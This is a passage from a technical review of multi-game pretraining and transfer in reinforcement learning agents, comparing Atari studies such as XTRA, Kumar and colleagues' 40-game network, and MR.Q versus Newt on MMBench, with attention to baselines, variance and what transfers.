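| Larger network, not pretrained, new game plus old recordings | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Full XTRA | 1.36 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

Pretraining followed by ordinary fine-tuning, the setup closest to that of Mandi and colleagues, gains only 4% here. It does much better than the larger network trained from scratch (1.04 against 0.79), but most of that difference only makes up for the harm done by the larger size. Most of the 23% gain appears when the agent also keeps practising the old games.

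These averages compare raw scores without subtracting the score from random play, which understates the change in some games. In *Centipede*, random play scores 2,091 points, EfficientZero 3,323 and XTRA 5,681. XTRA's raw score is 71% higher than EfficientZero's, but its gain over random play is 2.9 times as large, which is the transfer ratio.

Random variation between runs is also large. In *Demon Attack*, three of the five XTRA runs scored below EfficientZero's average of 11,523, but a single run of 27,574 raised XTRA's mean to 14,141. In *Assault*, the EfficientZero runs in the table average 1,027 points, while the original EfficientZero paper reported 1,263. This 23% difference is as large as XTRA's average gain.

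Xu and colleagues then pretrained on eight games that they considered diverse and tested on five others. The mean human-normalised score rose from 129% with EfficientZero to 187%, but the median rose only from 33% to 35%. *Krull* accounted for two thirds of the rise in the mean and *Assault* for almost all of the rest, while the score on *Seaquest* fell. The pretraining games are also less diverse than described, since the player shoots at enemies in seven of the eight (*Carnival*, *Centipede*, *Phoenix*, *Pooyan*, *River Raid*, *Wizard of Wor* and *Yars' Revenge*). The eighth is *Video Pinball*.

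The mean rose with the number of pretraining games, from 123% for the same network with none to 165% with two, 174% with four and 187% with eight. But each extra game also added about 1 million recorded steps, so the experiment cannot show whether the gain came from the variety of games or the amount of data.

Gains in live play were unreliable in another study too. Kumar and colleagues found that live fine-tuning on *Space Invaders*, one of their five held-out games, did not work well with any of their pretrained encoders. They suspect that an encoder trained on recordings does not help an agent explore, which the agent does not need to do in the test on recordings.

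### New variants of known games

A new variant of a familiar game is easier to transfer to than a different game, because the network has already seen most of what is on the screen. Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on several of one game's built-in variants and then fine-tuned it on variants it had not seen. They kept the total amount of pretraining fixed while changing the number of variants, and the agents that trained on more variants transferred better. The experiments with different games lacked this control, so agents that trained on more games also got more training in total.

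Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned their 40-game network on altered versions of three of its training games. The altered *Freeway* adds buses and more, faster traffic. In *Hero*, the agent starts at level 5. In *Breakout*, the bricks are invisible unless the ball has just hit one. After 3 million live frames, about 14 hours of play, the pretrained agent did much better than the same network trained from scratch. It also beat a single-game DQN that had trained for 50 million frames.

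The factor of 16 is based only on frames of the new variant. The pretrained network had also learned from recordings of the ordinary version of the same game, with 10 million steps (40 million frames, at four frames per step) in the smaller set of recordings and 50 million steps (200 million frames) in the larger. Across both versions of *Breakout*, the agent's total experience was 43 million or 203 million frames, compared with 50 million for DQN.

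The result still has practical value, since an agent that already knows *Breakout* can adapt to a new version in a few hours. But it does not show that the other 39 games helped. To test that, a researcher could pretrain one network on ordinary *Breakout* alone and another on all 40 games, then fine-tune both on the version with invisible bricks. The results come from only two runs, and DQN is an older method that used a much smaller network.

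Kim and colleagues suggest that many variants are hardly new tasks. When they tested their encoders on altered modes of 21 of the training games, the pretraining methods ranked much as they had on the original games. The encoders that had learned from rewards again did best, which suggests that the rewards in the variants were very similar to those in the original games.

### Held-out tasks on MMBench

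MMBench, the set of 200 mostly robot-control tasks, allows a test with much more varied pretraining. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares two agents on it. Newt, which Hansen and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns a world model and plans with it. MR.Q learns to predict the next internal state, the reward and the end of the episode, but uses these predictions only to train its network, not to plan.

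Both agents trained on the 200 tasks for 10 million steps in all. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of each agent on each of 28 held-out tasks, for 200,000 live steps per task.

| Steps on the new task | MR.Q | Newt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 200,000 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

MR.Q beat Newt on 17 of the 28 tasks. Both agents were pretrained, so the gap measures which one transfers better, not whether pretraining beats starting from scratch. Most of the score came from practice on the new task. Newt is also a weak baseline at this budget, since a simpler agent without an image or state encoder matched or beat it in all four groups of tasks where the two were compared.

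The averages pool tasks from several groups, so they cannot be used to tell how either agent did on an unseen Atari game. If Atari games made up the same share of the held-out tasks as of the training tasks, about four held-out tasks would be Atari games, too few to affect the average much. In the main MMBench experiments, the agents read the console's memory instead of the screen, so they could not have transferred visual features from one Atari game to another.

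### Does similarity explain the disagreement?

If Mandi and colleagues are right that Atari games have too little in common, pretraining should help only when the old games resemble the new one. Xu and colleagues tested this by pretraining XTRA on maze games and then fine-tuning it on shooters. The agent learned the shooters no faster than EfficientZero did from scratch, whereas pretraining on other shooters gave a clear gain. The network, method and target games were the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that similarity matters.

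Mandi and colleagues' results outside Atari also suggest that pretraining helps more when the new task is similar to the training tasks. Pretraining clearly helped in the platform game CoinRun and in a set of robot-arm tasks. But the CoinRun agent pretrained for 100 million steps, 100 times as many as the Atari agent, so longer pretraining may also explain some of the difference.

Similarity between games does not fully explain when pretraining helps. Xu and colleagues also pretrained CURL, an agent that learns action values without a model of the game, on the same related games that had helped XTRA. CURL averaged 0.74 of EfficientZero's score when trained from scratch and 0.72 when fine-tuned after pretraining, so pretraining did not help it. CURL did not keep practicing the old games during fine-tuning, and XTRA gained only 4% without that practice, so the way an agent fine-tunes may matter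 more than whether it has a model.

Mandi and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both tested on *Pong* and *Ms. Pacman*, but only Kumar and colleagues found a clear average gain. Their method produced that gain with recordings but failed in live play on *Space Invaders*. Both of these tests used the same old games, so the similarity between old and new games cannot explain the difference.

The amount of pretraining lines up better with the results across studies.

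| Study | Old games | Steps per old game | Steps on the new game | Gain over scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandi and colleagues | up to 10 | about 100,000, live | 100,000, live | no clear gain |
| Kim and colleagues | 50 | 200,000, recorded | 50,000, recorded or live | slight, with the best objectives |
| Xu and colleagues | 4 | about 1 million, recorded | 100,000, live | 23% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 40 | 10 to 50 million, recorded | about 500,000, recorded | 45% |

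Across the four studies, the gain grows with the number of steps per old game, but four studies are too few to prove a trend, especially when they also differ in method, network size and type of test. Kim and colleagues found that ten times more recorded play improved results on known games but had mixed effects on new ones, although training made only a tenth as many passes over the larger set. They also found that recordings of mixed quality prepared an encoder for unfamiliar games better than expert recordings did, probably because experts repeat the same few patterns.

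Network size probably adds to the gains from pretraining. XTRA's larger encoder lowered scores when trained from scratch but raised them slightly with full pretraining, and Kumar and colleagues used a far larger network than is usual for a single game. Pretraining may help partly by making it possible to use a large network at all. Mandi and colleagues used a small network that learns well from scratch on little data, so pretraining had less to improve.

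Most likely, the similarity between games limits how much an agent can gain, while the amount of pretraining and the method of fine-tuning determine how much of that gain it achieves. An experiment could separate these effects by pretraining the same agent on either related or unrelated games, for either 100,000 or 10 million steps per game. If related games helped only after long pretraining, that would explain why Mandi and colleagues found so little benefit.

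### Seeing, predicting and deciding

An agent trained on many games may recognise objects in a new game more easily, better predict what will happen next, or already know what to do. Most of the studies measure these benefits together, but Xu and colleagues separated them on the five shooters by loading only parts of the pretrained network and starting the rest from random weights.

- **The image encoder alone** gave only a slight gain over scratch, mainly early in training.
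- **The encoder and the dynamics function**, which predicts the next internal state and the reward after each action, gave most of XTRA's gain.
- **The prediction head**, which suggests actions and estimates values, added nothing significant.

This suggests that an agent moving between shooters mostly carries over knowledge of how the game responds to actions, rather than what the screen looks like or which action to choose. Xu and colleagues point out that the prediction head is a small part of the network and may simply be quick to relearn. A frozen encoder helped at first but held the agent back later, so the visual features did not fit the new games exactly.

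Kumar and colleagues did get a large gain from the encoder alone. Their encoder was much bigger and contained nearly everything the network had learned, since only a few layers followed it. It had also learned by predicting action values, so it may have stored information about rewards and threats as well as the appearance of objects. "Visual features" is therefore a loose label for what an encoder transfers to a new game.

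Kim and colleagues mapped where on the screen their encoders' activity was concentrated. In *Space Invaders*, a training game, the encoders that had learned from actions or rewards focused on the player's cannon, while the one that had learned from the order of frames did not. The same was true in *Assault*, which none of the encoders had been trained on. Knowing which object the player controls is useful in any shooter, and it involves more than appearance, though it is not a strategy. Kim and colleagues found that this knowledge did not help in *Surround*, where the player has to avoid trails.

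The clearest test of whether strategy carries over is to let a pretrained agent play the new game without any practice. XTRA did this in all ten of its games and scored below random play in six of them. In *Phoenix*, though, it scored 8,073 points, almost three quarters of what EfficientZero reached after 100,000 steps of practice. It had learned to shoot in *Assault*, *Carnival*, *Centipede* and *Demon Attack*, and that was evidently enough to play *Phoenix* well. When *Assault* or *Demon Attack* was the new game, the pretrained agent scored worse than random play, so even among shooters a strategy carries over only sometimes.
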